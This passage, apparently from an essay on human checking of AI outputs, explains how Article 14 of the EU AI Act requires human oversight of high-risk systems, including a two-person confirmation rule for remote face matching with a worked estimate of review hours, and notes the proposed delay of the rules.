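Laws can do the same. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article generally doesn't set how many outputs they must check, so a company could comply and still reduce its checking as the system improves.

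The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This sets f at 100% and doubles the number of readers. If each person takes three minutes per match, 1,000 matches a month require 100 hours of checking, and 4,600 require 460. A more accurate system would produce fewer false matches, but the required checks would still apply to every match.

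Most of the act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in most cases until as late as December 2027. The rules don't cover an ordinary bug fix, so most software companies can still decide how much of their agents' code anyone reads. Where the two-person rule applies, a regulator can easily confirm that two people approved a match, but will find it much harder to tell whether either looked closely.
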